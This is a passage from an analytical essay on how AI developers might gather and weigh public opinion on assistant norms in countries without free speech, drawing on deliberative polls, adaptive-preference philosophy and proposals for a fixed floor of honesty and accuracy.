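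Neither CDDRL nor Meta discusses in these summaries whether people in Saudi Arabia or Turkey felt free to speak. This is an important omission because Saudi courts have sentenced people to decades in prison for social media posts. CDDRL reports that participants rated the forum highly and felt it exposed them to other perspectives. That is mildly encouraging, but participants who were being cautious about what they said would also have praised the forum.

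Caution may have had little effect on the answers because the questions were fairly safe. CDDRL's overview of the proposals covers memory, transparency, emotional cues and relationships, but not criticism of a government. A Saudi participant who says that an agent should ask before remembering her shopping habits implies nothing about the king. Her answer is probably sincere, but it doesn't show that she would answer a question about political criticism honestly.

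The preference for cultural tailoring is more ambiguous. A participant may want an agent that understands her dialect and religious holidays, or one that avoids subjects her government dislikes. Meta reads the forum's results as support for its plans for personalised AI, but Meta itself put personalisation on the agenda.

Meta held another forum on AI agents in November 2025, with companies including Microsoft and PayPal. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports a sample of 503 people in India and the United States.

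### A town budget in China

An earlier poll in China gave participants more power than any of these forums. In 2005, officials in the township of Zeguo had about 40 million yuan to spend and a list of 30 possible projects, including roads, parks and sewage works, that would have cost 137 million yuan in total. They agreed to fund the projects that a random sample of residents rated highest after discussing them.

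Fishkin and colleagues helped the officials prepare the questionnaire and the briefing. Of the 275 people sampled, 269 answered the first survey, 257 came to the one-day event and 235 completed the final questionnaire. Participants each received 50 yuan, then about $6. Local high school teachers, trained not to reveal their own opinions, moderated the discussions in 16 small groups.

Ratings of 12 of the 30 projects changed significantly by a lenient statistical standard. Support for all three sewage projects rose. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating of a treatment plant at Danyan rose from 7.5 to 9.1. The average rating of the second stage of Wenchang Park, a kind of town square that was meant to improve Zeguo's image, fell from 5.2 to 3.5. Support rose for a main road through several villages and fell for several roads that served particular villages.

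The government kept its promise to fund the highest-rated projects. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab believes this was the first deliberative poll that a government ran itself and then turned into policy.

Organisers drew the sample from a household registration list, which probably missed most of the roughly 120,000 migrants who made up half of Zeguo's population. Two-thirds of participants were men, because families could choose who answered. Fishkin and colleagues say that later Chinese polls avoided this problem by selecting individuals. The comparisons of ratings use answers from only 81 to 167 people per project, although 235 people completed both surveys.

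Zeguo shows that people in a closed autocracy can discuss public questions, change their minds and reject a prestige project, but not that they would criticise the people in charge. The committee that organised the experts and the briefing included the town's Party secretary and a senior official from the city's propaganda department. Local officials had designed all 30 projects, and residents who thought corruption was Zeguo's main problem could not express that in their ratings.

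### Influence or control

In a 2011 article, Baogang He, who worked on the Zeguo poll, and the political theorist Mark Warren called this kind of consultation "authoritarian deliberation." Rulers decide what people may discuss and whether to act on the result, but they let public arguments influence their decisions on the questions they allow. The concept distinguishes a government that listens to reasons from one that voters can remove, though people often assume the two go together.

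He and Warren saw two possible outcomes. Discussion might strengthen authoritarian rule by giving officials better information and making their decisions easier to accept. Or people who get used to having a say about roads might demand a say in who governs them, and the country might gradually become more democratic.

There is evidence that consultation gives people real influence. When the town of Zeguo consulted its residents, they changed which projects it paid for. Villages in the surrounding city also held consultations, including 1,190 local meetings called "sincere heart-to-heart discussions" between 1996 and 2000, by an official count.

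Those who see consultation as a form of control can point out that in China the Communist Party sets its limits. ChinaFile's *China's Experiment with Deliberative Democracy* describes hearings, questionnaires and online suggestion boxes as a compromise that the Party increasingly favoured, because they gather opinions without conceding universal suffrage. China was still a closed autocracy at the end of 2025, so the more hopeful outcome has not happened nationally.

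Both readings fit Zeguo, where residents influenced what was chosen from a list that officials controlled. For an AI developer, the officials' control is the greater problem, because a government that can remove the critical-account norm from a survey can also keep it off the agenda of a deliberation, even if the deliberation is sincere and well run.

Polls elsewhere have also kept to practical subjects. Uganda's first deliberative polls, in 2014, dealt with land use, resettlement and population growth in two districts prone to landslides and floods. Many participants could not read, so organisers turned the briefing into videos. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, list the larger polls on a Stanford video platform that they helped to develop. In Tunisia, 263 people discussed waste management in February 2025. Three polls in Hong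 Kong covered energy or climate, including one in July 2020, just after Beijing imposed a national security law there. Polls on the same platform in Japan and Taiwan also covered energy, so the choice of subjects does not prove censorship.

In 2017 Mongolia passed a law requiring a deliberative poll before parliament amends the constitution, and 669 randomly selected citizens met that April. Their support for a second chamber of parliament fell by about half, and the 2019 amendments did not create one. Because Mongolia is a democracy, this case mainly shows that deliberation can shape a constitution outside the richest countries, and it provides little evidence about how people behave when they are afraid.

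### Other participants as witnesses

In a private survey, a respondent has to worry about who might see her answer. In a small group, everyone hears it. If each of the others has the same small chance *p* of reporting her, independently of the rest, then in a group of *n* people

chance that somebody reports her = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

With 16 people, the average in Zeguo, and a 1 per cent chance for each, the result is about 14 per cent. The respondent in the earlier example stood to gain 2 units by speaking truthfully and to lose 500 if interrogated. At this risk her expected loss would be 70, so she would need a far stronger reason to speak.

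A critic of the official position can keep quiet in the group and still answer the final questionnaire honestly if it is truly confidential, but the other participants won't hear her argument. If every critic does this, participants hear the official case in both the briefing and the discussion.

Recordings add to the danger because they last. The Stanford platform keeps audio, a transcript of who said what, and information about each participant's browser and device. Supervisors can also enter a room without participants seeing them. These features help organisers fix technical problems and deal with abuse, and researchers have matched transcripts with the speakers' survey answers to study who speaks and who changes their mind. If a government obtained these files, it could connect a person's voice to her supposedly confidential survey answers.

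Some features that make a discussion fairer in a democracy could put people at risk elsewhere. The platform privately prompts anyone who has not spoken for a while, typically three minutes, and may suggest the argument that the group has discussed least. In Germany this helps shy people join in and brings neglected arguments into the discussion. In an autocracy, someone may be staying silent for her own safety, and the group may have neglected an argument because everyone is afraid to mention it.

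Participants can also report someone as abusive or off-topic. The platform then polls the others in the room and passes the result to a human supervisor. A loyalist could report anyone who mentions the government, and the outcome would depend on who employs the supervisor. The teachers who moderated in Zeguo may have been neutral, but participants who knew that the state paid the teachers might still have spoken carefully.

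Anonymity would help, though it can make discussion worse. Gelauff and colleagues cite a review which concluded that identifying participants makes online discussion more rational and civil but may discourage people from taking part. Organisers can at least let people use screen names. A poll in Nepal used audio without video, though listeners can still recognise a voice.

### Who speaks and who gives way

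The best-known objections to deliberation apply in free countries too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that discussion pushes a group towards a more extreme version of the opinion most of its members already hold. Others have worried that men, or richer and better-educated people, will dominate. In 2022, the political scientist Robert Luskin and colleagues published an analysis of small groups from 21 deliberative polls and found that neither problem occurred routinely. A likely reason is that the polls had balanced briefings and trained moderators, which ordinary conversations lack.

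In the chatbot forum, Chang and colleagues found that views generally converged between people who had used chatbots and people who had not. But among Brazilians, the gap between men and women on whether chatbots should be humanlike grew from 7 to 14 points. In Germany, participants under 25 moved further from older ones on the same question.

The forum provides weak evidence on education. Chang and colleagues describe large differences between people with only primary schooling and everyone else, but that group included only 11 participants in the United States (2.8 per cent) and 4 in Spain. Groups this small can't show whether better-educated people swayed the rest, and most discussion rooms would have had nobody with only primary schooling.

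Zeguo is a better test because only about one in five participants had finished high school and nearly two-thirds were farmers. About 17 per cent were business owners. If the business owners had dominated the discussions, support for roads connecting factories to the main roads would probably have risen, but it fell.

Where speech is not free, an official may dominate a discussion without talking much. He might use a single 45-second turn, the platform's default, to say that the government already publishes full accounts of its record, and everyone else then knows the approved answer. Speaking times would still look equal, and a test for polarisation might find nothing unusual because everyone ends up agreeing.

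Deliberative polls are designed to reduce pressure to conform. Moderators don't ask for a show of hands or a consensus, and participants in an online room vote privately on when to move to the next topic. But the group still has to choose which questions to send to the experts. On the Stanford platform, participants rank the questions, and a Borda count combines their rankings. With four questions, each person's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last none.

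Suppose that in a group of ten, four people rank a question about censorship first. The other six would honestly rank it second but put it last because they don't trust the system. The question then gets 12 points instead of 24. If the group likes the other three questions equally, each gets 16 points instead of 12, and the censorship question drops from first place to last. The expert panel never hears it, although everyone in the group thought it was worth asking.

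### AI moderators

Automated moderation means there is one fewer person who might report participants or whom they might want to please. The Stanford platform manages the speaking queue and timetable without a moderator character, though human supervisors can intervene. It uses AI to transcribe speech, flag abusive language and track which arguments people have raised.

Automated moderation seems to change opinions about as much as human moderation does. In a Finnish experiment that Gelauff and colleagues describe, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, talk by video with a human moderator, or use the Stanford platform with automated moderation. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. An experiment in Nepal had similar results despite more technical difficulties.

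Neither experiment tested whether participants were less afraid without a human moderator. Finland is a poor place to study this, because people there have little to fear from a moderator. In an autocracy, the benefit of removing the moderator would depend on whether people worry more about the moderator or about the computer that records them.

### Statements written by AI

AI can also write down what a group agrees on. In *Science* in 2024, Michael Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system that does this, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that might represent the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predictions to choose which statements to show the group, then revises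 the winning statement after members criticise it.

In tests in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the revised statements reflected minority criticism as well as the majority's opinion.

Where speech is dangerous, one advantage of this procedure is that it protects participants from one another. They write their opinions alone, and nobody in the group can tell who contributed a particular sentence to the final statement. But the operator still has the original texts, so the procedure does not protect participants from the operator or from a government that can demand the operator's records.

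The system also can't represent an opinion that nobody writes down. Suppose three members of a group of five want an assistant to give critical accounts of the government, but two of those three write something bland. The model receives only one critical opinion and drafts a cautious statement. Those two may then rank the statement highly because that is safer, and the organiser publishes a consensus that most of the group does not share. If the model's answers are more favourable to the government in the local language, as Waight and colleagues found for China, it could draft an even more cautious statement.

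A newer idea is to let AI agents speak for people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* reports a 2026 experiment that compares three arrangements. In the first, each participant gives an interview, and an agent then represents her views in a discussion with other agents that play members of the public, governments and companies. In the second, she also gives an interview, but an AI policy writer relies on the interviews alone. In the third, she skips the interview and joins a discussion with the agents herself. None of the three requires her to reveal an opinion to other members of the public, but an interviewer that learns enough to speak for her also creates a detailed record of what she thinks.

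*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested whether language models could replace the participants in a deliberative poll, using one held in South Korea in 2017 on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. For each model, the study created 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated them, but failed to reproduce either the real panel's starting opinions or how those opinions changed. Debate did not consistently bring the agents closer to the panel than having each one reason alone. South Koreans could answer the original survey freely, but in a country where people could not, the agents' records would contain only the opinions that respondents had dared to state.

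## Should preferences formed under bad institutions guide AI behaviour?

Suppose a developer runs a flawless survey in a country whose government controls the news. The developer asks whether an AI assistant should give a critical account of the government's record when a user requests one, and 40 per cent say yes while 60 per cent say no. The developer now knows what people there think, but still has to decide how much weight to give opinions that the government helped to form.

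### Sour grapes and low expectations

In La Fontaine's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (1983) uses the fox to challenge utilitarians who judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping them from him seems to do no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them out of reach. Similarly, someone who has never been able to buy a critical newspaper because the government bans them may decide that they print only gossip. If the government cites his opinion to defend the ban, it is relying on a view that the ban produced.

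Elster distrusts these preferences because people form them without noticing or choosing to. Martha Nussbaum (2000), in *Women and Human Development*, thinks his objection covers too many preferences. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and like most people with such dreams, she adjusted to what she could do. She thinks this is often good. She worries about people who stop wanting something they have a right to, such as safety from a violent husband. Telling these cases apart requires a theory of what people have a right to, as well as an account of how they came to want less.

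The economist Amartya Sen, whose examples Nussbaum uses, focused on deprived people who have never expected much. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, researchers surveyed people near Calcutta about their health. Among widowers, 45.6 per cent called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows in India tended to be especially short of food and medical care. A government that allocated medical care based on these answers would have given priority to the widowers.

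A doctor could examine the widows and show that their answers about their health were misleading. No examination can show whether an assistant should criticise a government, so a developer cannot prove the 60 per cent wrong in this way. The developer can only point to things they don't know or have never been able to try.

What people say after a change is useful evidence. Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they would not have chosen to go back. The students in Beijing who paid to keep their access to foreign websites are a similar but milder case.

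Nussbaum rejects two extreme views of such preferences. Subjective welfarism counts all existing preferences equally, which would have left the village without clean water because nobody was asking for it. What she calls platonism gives desires no weight once there is an independent argument about what is good, so the women's satisfaction with the changes would not matter. Nussbaum thinks politics should come from people and what matters to them, so she always gives some weight to what they want. Breakey writes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would wholly deny that adaptive preferences have moral weight.

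### Khader's warning

The philosopher Serene Khader argued in a 2011 book about women in poor countries that outsiders can easily see adaptive preferences where there are none (summarised in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that a person formed in conditions unfavourable to flourishing, and that the person might give up after examining it and experiencing something better. Khader does not think that people with such preferences are irrational or unable to judge. They often fail to want what is good for them in one part of their lives while pursuing it energetically in others.

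Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make, and a developer could make all of them with the 60 per cent.

People's answers about how AI should behave may reflect a choice between bad options rather than what they really want. For example, a woman might oppose an assistant giving critical accounts only because she expects the government to block any assistant that does.

It could also overlook a trade-off that somebody else has imposed. Khader describes a woman who cares about her health but risks HIV infection because she could lose her income and physical safety if she refused unprotected sex. Likewise, a father who uses an assistant to understand his daughter's prescriptions might give up political answers to keep the medical ones.

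Finally, the developer could mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. Some people think criticism of leaders belongs in a petition or a meeting, where the person responsible can reply, and that a machine should not write it. They might still think so after years of reading a free press.

The reviewer objects that Khader sometimes moves from a moral premise to a conclusion about people's minds. The claim that people's preferences are not their own could be true even if it is disrespectful to tell them so. She also asks why anyone should call a preference adaptive if it was a sensible choice in bad conditions, since only the conditions are then wrong. This gives developers a reason to ask people why they oppose the norm and what they would want if the government could not block the assistant.

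Some philosophers would trust the person's own judgement more. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences that look like sour grapes are fully rational, and that the test of a preference is what the person herself thinks of it. If she knows that state television shaped her opinion and still approves of that opinion on reflection, an outsider has less reason to set it aside.

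It is unclear how common adaptive preferences are. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, cites a specialist in development who found only limited support for the idea and thought the evidence hard to interpret. Robeyns still considers the phenomenon real, and one of her examples comes from a rich democracy. A study of British people born in 1970 found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to stay in full-time education at sixteen when they had the option. Excluding opinions because they were shaped by adaptation would therefore exclude some opinions in every country.

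### The argument for a fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, argue that developers should not adapt AI to whatever values people happen to hold. (Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI reflect the variety of human values instead of an average.) Their argument has four steps:

1. Values and institutions sustain each other.
2. A model that follows local preferences would therefore strengthen corrupt institutions where they exist.
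3. A model that has to be accurate, honest, competent and lawful would weaken them, because they depend on secrecy, manipulated facts and selective rules.
4. Developers should make those four qualities a fixed floor and let local preferences decide only what lies above it.

Values can keep an institution going. Imagine a country where everyone believes the system is rigged. Hardly anyone starts a business that depends on trusting strangers. A woman who tries fails because nobody trusts her, and her neighbours take this as proof that they were right. New laws may not help if people still expect the old behaviour. Kazeev and Phan also cite research showing that Italian cities which governed themselves in the Middle Ages still have stronger civic life, centuries after those governments disappeared. They acknowledge that geography and ideas matter too, but reply that their argument holds as long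 as values contribute to the problem, whatever first caused it.

The argument is less secure when extended to AI. If someone in a clientelist country asks how to get a government job, an assistant that has adapted to local custom might explain which official to flatter and draft the message. Millions of such answers could make the custom harder to escape. But Kazeev and Phan do not measure an assistant's effect on corruption, and their claim that encoding a failing society's preferences "guarantees its persistence" is too strong, because societies have escaped corrupt arrangements even though schools and newspapers passed on the old values.

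Survey evidence that *wasta*, the use of personal connections, is common does not show that people approve of it. In the World Values Survey, roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through *wasta* was extremely widespread or quite common. A 2019 survey by the anti-corruption group Transparency International found that 54 per cent of people in Lebanon and 25 per cent in Jordan had used connections to obtain public services. People who say *wasta* is widespread may be complaining about it, and those who used it may have had no other way to see a doctor.

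Answers to the question on bribery come closer to approval. Fewer than half of the respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work was "never justifiable". But the survey uses a ten-point scale, and the other respondents include people who chose the second-lowest point and condemn nearly all bribes. The result therefore doesn't show that a majority wants an AI assistant that tolerates bribery.

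Kazeev and Phan say that such attitudes are rational adaptations to bad institutions rather than defects of character. They find the same gap in rich democracies between what people want and what they do. In a 2023 survey, 68 per cent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, and 53 per cent agreed that political connections are the only way to succeed in business. These respondents were also describing what they see around them.

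Kazeev and Phan's figures on children show how far practice and opinion can differ. About 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month, but only about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A model trained on what parents do would be much more tolerant of hitting than one trained on what they believe. Much of Kazeev and Phan's evidence is therefore a better argument against training AI to copy people's behaviour, or to give the replies they reward in the moment, than against asking people what the norms should be.

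### How the floor would work

The four parts of the floor have different roles. Competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, is the goal. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how a model may pursue it:

maximise competence, subject to accuracy, honesty and lawfulness

A model may not be even slightly dishonest to be much more competent. It may write a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial or exaggerate a drug's benefits to get a patient to take it, even if the drug would make the patient healthier. It refuses when it can't help without crossing a limit.

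Above the floor, local preferences can decide many things, such as how formal an assistant is, which country's law it assumes applies, and how it weighs family duty against independence in career advice. Kazeev and Phan put a value in this category if no external benchmark shows which side is right and a model could adopt either side without falling below the floor.

The floor rules out part of what the 60 per cent want when a user asks for a critical account of the government's record. If hospital waiting times have doubled, an assistant must not say they have fallen, however many people would prefer that answer. Where the law allows criticism, the assistant should also provide the critical account, because refusing would be incompetent. Local opinion could still influence the tone and whether the assistant mentions failures that nobody has asked about.

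### Who sets the floor, and under whose law?

Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with their reasons, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They don't think this needs a new institution, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern these qualities in practice. But being able to challenge a rule gives people much less power than voting on it. A farmer in Turkmenistan has no seat on any of these bodies and may not be able to read the document she would need to challenge.

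They reply that a legitimate process can produce bad norms, since majorities have often voted to exclude or discriminate against others. They add that the usual alternative isn't democratic either, because a model trained on human ratings reflects the preferences of whichever raters the company paid. Both points are fair, but they show only that other arrangements have faults too, not that companies and evaluators have the authority to set the floor.

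Lawfulness is the most difficult part of the floor when the government is repressive. Kazeev and Phan define the rule of law as rules that apply predictably and uniformly to citizens and the state, and they stress that this does not mean obeying every statute. Their definition rules out helping with bribes or fabricated evidence. But a ban on criticism would pass a test of uniformity if the government applied it consistently to ministers as well as farmers. The floor needs another principle to explain what is wrong with such a ban.

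Kazeev and Phan treat such laws differently depending on whether they require silence or lies. If a law requires an assistant to leave something out, the developer should read the law as narrowly as possible, comply, and tell users that a legal rule affected the answer. They apply this approach to the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people have some information about themselves removed from search results. If the law also forbids telling users, the developer should publish a general description of the restrictions in each country. If a law requires an assistant to state a falsehood, the assistant should refuse to discuss the subject. If the law also forbids refusing, the developer has to obey or leave the market.

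Under this approach, an assistant in a country that bans criticism would neither praise the government falsely nor list its failures. That protects users from lies but leaves censorship in place. A woman who has never heard about problems in the hospitals won't learn of them from the assistant. If the law also forbids the assistant from saying that it has left something out, she may not realize that anything is missing, and could end up with a false picture of her country even though everything the assistant told her was true.

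Another objection is that the floor itself comes from a particular culture, the West since the Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of the floor comes from within some tradition, but they reply that each part can be judged by something other than popularity: accuracy by reality, competence by results, honesty by whether the model says what it represents as true, and lawfulness by how predictably officials apply rules.

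This works well for accuracy, because waiting times don't depend on anyone's culture, but less well for choosing which qualities to include in the floor. Someone may agree that honesty is measurable and still think kindness to a dying patient matters more. External facts also aren't enough to judge a government. An assistant can check that the economy grew by 6 per cent and that 40 journalists are in prison, but calling this record good or bad means deciding how much each fact matters.

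### The claim to a say

The simplest reason to count the 60 per cent is that they will have to live with the norm. If a developer ignores them, the company or majorities in other countries will decide for them. A rule that counted opinions only from liberal democracies would let 7 per cent of humanity decide how assistants treat everyone else. It also would not guarantee independent opinions, because advertisers, parties and partisan media influence people's views in those countries too.

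Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine arguments for letting affected people, instead of experts, decide how AI should behave. They start from the premise that reasonable people disagree deeply about right and wrong, and about whether there is a single right answer. A developer therefore can't justify a norm by proving it correct, but a democratic process might justify it by giving everyone affected a part in the decision.

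Steingrüber and Baum consider the argument that crowds make good decisions. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. If each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority among 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and the majority among 1,001 voters more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. If misleading news lowers each voter's chance of being right to 45 per cent, the majority among 1,001 voters is almost certain to be wrong. Voters who all watch the same channel also don't judge independently, as the theorem requires. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile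 with the uncertainty that motivated the vote.

They find another argument more promising: people who set an assistant's rules may be coercing those who use it. If your assistant will not buy meat because its designers object to meat, they have restricted what you can do. This would justify a democratic process over expert judgement only if four things are true:

- An assistant's rules can really coerce its users.
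- That coercion would be unjustified without a democratic process.
- A democratic process can justify it.
- Experts have no other way to prevent or justify it.

Whether an assistant coerces you depends on your alternatives. An assistant that refuses to buy meat for you is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket if you can easily buy the meat yourself or switch to another assistant. Experts could therefore prevent coercion by ensuring that people can choose between assistants with different rules. In an open market, that choice weakens the case for a vote. The argument from coercion is strongest in countries where the government licenses only one assistant, because users can't switch, but a fair vote is also hardest to hold there.

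If coercion is the concern, the argument is also awkward for the 60 per cent, because people who want critical accounts have the stronger complaint. The norm applies only when a user asks for a critical account, so anyone who dislikes criticism can avoid it by not asking. If the assistant refuses, users who want a critical account can't get one from it.

A single yes-or-no question hides this difference. Suppose 35 of the 60 per cent don't want critical accounts themselves but don't mind if others request them, and the other 25 want nobody to have them. Three-quarters of the public would then accept an assistant that provides them on request. Sen raised the same issue in 1970 with a character called Lewd, who wants to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and another called Prude, who doesn't want him to. Sen proved that a rule that always follows unanimous preferences can't also guarantee each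 person control over even a small part of his own life, because people have preferences about what their neighbours do. A developer has good reason to give Prude's opinion less weight when it concerns Lewd's reading than when it concerns Prude's own.

Steingrüber and Baum point out further limits. Voting rules rest on values such as equality, which some people reject, so something else has to justify the vote. What everyone can agree on may also be too vague to guide a model. And experts may have a justification of their own, because there are rules for deciding under moral uncertainty. One rule scores each action under each moral theory, weights each score by the probability that the theory is right, and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a developer gives a 70 per cent chance to a theory under which critical accounts score +10 and a 30 per cent chance to one under which they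 score −15. The total is 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, which beats a refusal scored at zero. But somebody has to choose the probabilities and scores, and the people affected may not accept them. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient alone, and they suggest combining the two and preventing any one assistant from becoming unavoidable.

### Four ways to treat the 60 per cent

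A developer could respond to the survey in four ways. The results in the table are based on further invented figures: 55 per cent of people support critical accounts after reading examples and arguments, and estimates of support under a free press range from 45 to 70 per cent.

| Response | What the developer would count | Likely default in this country |
|---|---|---|
| Count all views equally | 40 per cent for, 60 per cent against | Decline to give critical accounts |
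| Count them within human-rights limits | The same answers, except where they would restrict a protected right | Give critical accounts on request, if the limits protect access to information |
| Count only informed endorsement | Answers from people who know the alternatives and consequences | Give critical accounts on request, by a narrow majority |
| Estimate views under better conditions | A prediction of what people would think with a free press | Either, depending on the estimate |

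#### Equal counting

Equal counting treats nobody as too ignorant or oppressed to have an opinion, but it is circular. Nussbaum cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that preferences laws help to create can't by themselves justify those laws. Similarly, an assistant can't justify declining to criticise the government solely on the grounds that people who have heard little criticism say they don't want any. Equal counting also gives full weight to the 25 per cent who want to stop other people from asking.

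#### Human-rights limits

Limits based on human rights would leave most norms to the public but protect some whatever the majority thinks. The philosopher Iason Gabriel explored this possibility in a 2020 article on AI and values, arguing that developers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could accept, rather than the one true morality. One way is to find values that many traditions already share, and he suggested human rights as a candidate. Another is Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. Someone who might turn out to be a minister, a contented television viewer or the daughter of a political prisoner would probably allow critical accounts on request, because these would barely affect the viewer and could matter a great deal to the daughter. Gabriel also considered combining people's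 views by social choice. In later work with Geoff Keeling, he argued that AI should follow principles that come out of a fair process.

Some developers already use human rights in this way. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) notes that alignment researchers have drawn on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, citing Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude. Article 19 of the Declaration protects the freedom to seek and receive information, which supports giving a critical account to a user who asks for one.

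A shorter list of rights might not protect her. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the philosopher John Rawls asked how liberal societies should treat non-liberal ones. He called a people "decent" if it does not attack others, respects basic human rights and consults its members through the groups they belong to, even if members do not have an equal vote. He thought that liberal peoples should accept decent ones as equals and not press them to become liberal. His basic rights include life, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience. He suggested that only Articles 3 to 18 of the Declaration state human rights proper, which leaves out freedom of expression in Article 19.

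Rawls was writing about relations between peoples, not products, but his view supports more deference to local opinion than the full Declaration does. In a decent society, a developer might accept a default in which the AI directs people to a public hearing instead of writing up their complaints. But Rawls also required a decent government to let people express dissent and to reply seriously. A government that punishes criticism of its record would not qualify, so a developer would have less reason to defer to its citizens' acceptance of silence.

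#### Informed endorsement

Counting only informed endorsement makes a list of rights unnecessary, because people who understand the choice decide for themselves. It also fits Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* explains that this approach considers what people have reason to value as well as what they do value. Khader would have outsiders start with only a vague idea of flourishing and work out the details with the people concerned.

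Deciding who counts as informed is difficult. Suppose only 300 of 1,000 people finish the reading, and most of them are city graduates. A test meant to correct for censorship would then exclude the farmers, who may have the most experience of poor public services. The developer could reduce this problem by informing everyone it asks instead of discarding the answers of those who started out uninformed. Even then, the participants would differ from the millions of people who did not take part, who might still oppose the resulting norm but would have to live with it.

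#### Idealised preferences

The remaining response is to estimate what people would want under better conditions. Its most ambitious version is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. It would align AI with what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and were more united. Kazeev and Phan like the move away from current preferences but object that nobody knows how to predict what people would want under those conditions. They also worry that idealised people might approve of well-meant lies, which their floor forbids.

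An earlier attempt shows how hard it is to idealise people neutrally. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the facts, without pressure from authority or value-laden language. He thought this would remove the reluctance to collect rubbish for a living or to marry someone of another race, because people learn such attitudes from their culture and not from experience. Nussbaum replies that a child without cultural teaching might also lack a love of free speech or a passion for justice. In her view, Brandt reached conclusions he liked by building his own values into a method he called value-free.

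A developer would face the same temptation. If it gave a trial group one foreign newspaper and support for critical accounts rose from 40 to 58 per cent, it could call 58 per cent the country's real opinion. With a different newspaper, support might have reached only 47 per cent, so the default would depend on which newspaper the developer chose. People in the country would also struggle to contest the estimate. If a woman says that it misrepresents her, the developer can answer that censorship explains her objection, and she cannot prove otherwise.

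## What would a fair elicitation require?

However a developer decides to weigh public opinion, it needs a reasonably accurate measure of what people think and a process they have reason to accept. One doesn't guarantee the other. A company that secretly read everyone's private messages might learn exactly what a country thinks about AI without giving anyone a say. A public meeting would give people a say, but a show of hands could badly misrepresent public opinion if only people with a free afternoon came.

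### Seven conditions and how to test them

| Condition | Test that an outsider could check | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected can take part | The organiser names the main groups in advance, then publishes how many people from each took part and how many declined | Accuracy and legitimacy |
| People can answer safely | A random half of respondents get extra privacy, and their answers match the other half's | Accuracy and legitimacy |
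| People have competing information and time to use it | Participants can state the best argument on each side, and they know facts that official media leave out | Legitimacy, and accuracy if the target is endorsement |
| Questions mean the same to different groups | People from each group explain the questions in the same way | Accuracy, when comparing groups |
| People can add or contest questions | A public log shows every suggestion, who rejected it and why | Mainly legitimacy |
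| Organised groups cannot swing the result | Hired testers try to get in with fake accounts, and the organiser publishes how many succeeded | Accuracy and legitimacy |
| The organiser explains what it did with the results | A reader can trace every proposal to a decision and a reason | Legitimacy |

A survey can measure opinions accurately even if nobody can contest its questions. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected in advance shaped the feedback in its 2025 study. Even if the study measured people's opinions of those prompts perfectly, it could have missed the subject they cared about most.

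Failing one of these tests is usually more informative than passing it. If respondents criticise the government more on a private screen than aloud, they did not feel safe speaking aloud. If their answers stay the same, they may feel safe either way, or they may think the police can read the screen too.

The last condition needs work before the survey starts. OpenAI explained its decisions after its survey, but a developer could go further and publish in advance which results would change its behaviour document. That would make it harder to find reasons later for ignoring an unwelcome answer.

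### The Democracy Levels framework

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) presents the most developed published standard for such processes. Its Democracy Levels framework, partly inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars, describes how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process.

| Level | What the public process does | Example for the critical-account norm |
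|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The developer sets the norm alone |
| 1 | Informs | The developer reads the public's recommendations and interprets them as it likes |
| 2 | Specifies | The public's wording takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Binds | The developer has to adopt the wording if it is feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever the developer is about to release a new model |
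| 5 | Governs itself | The public also decides when and how to hold such processes |

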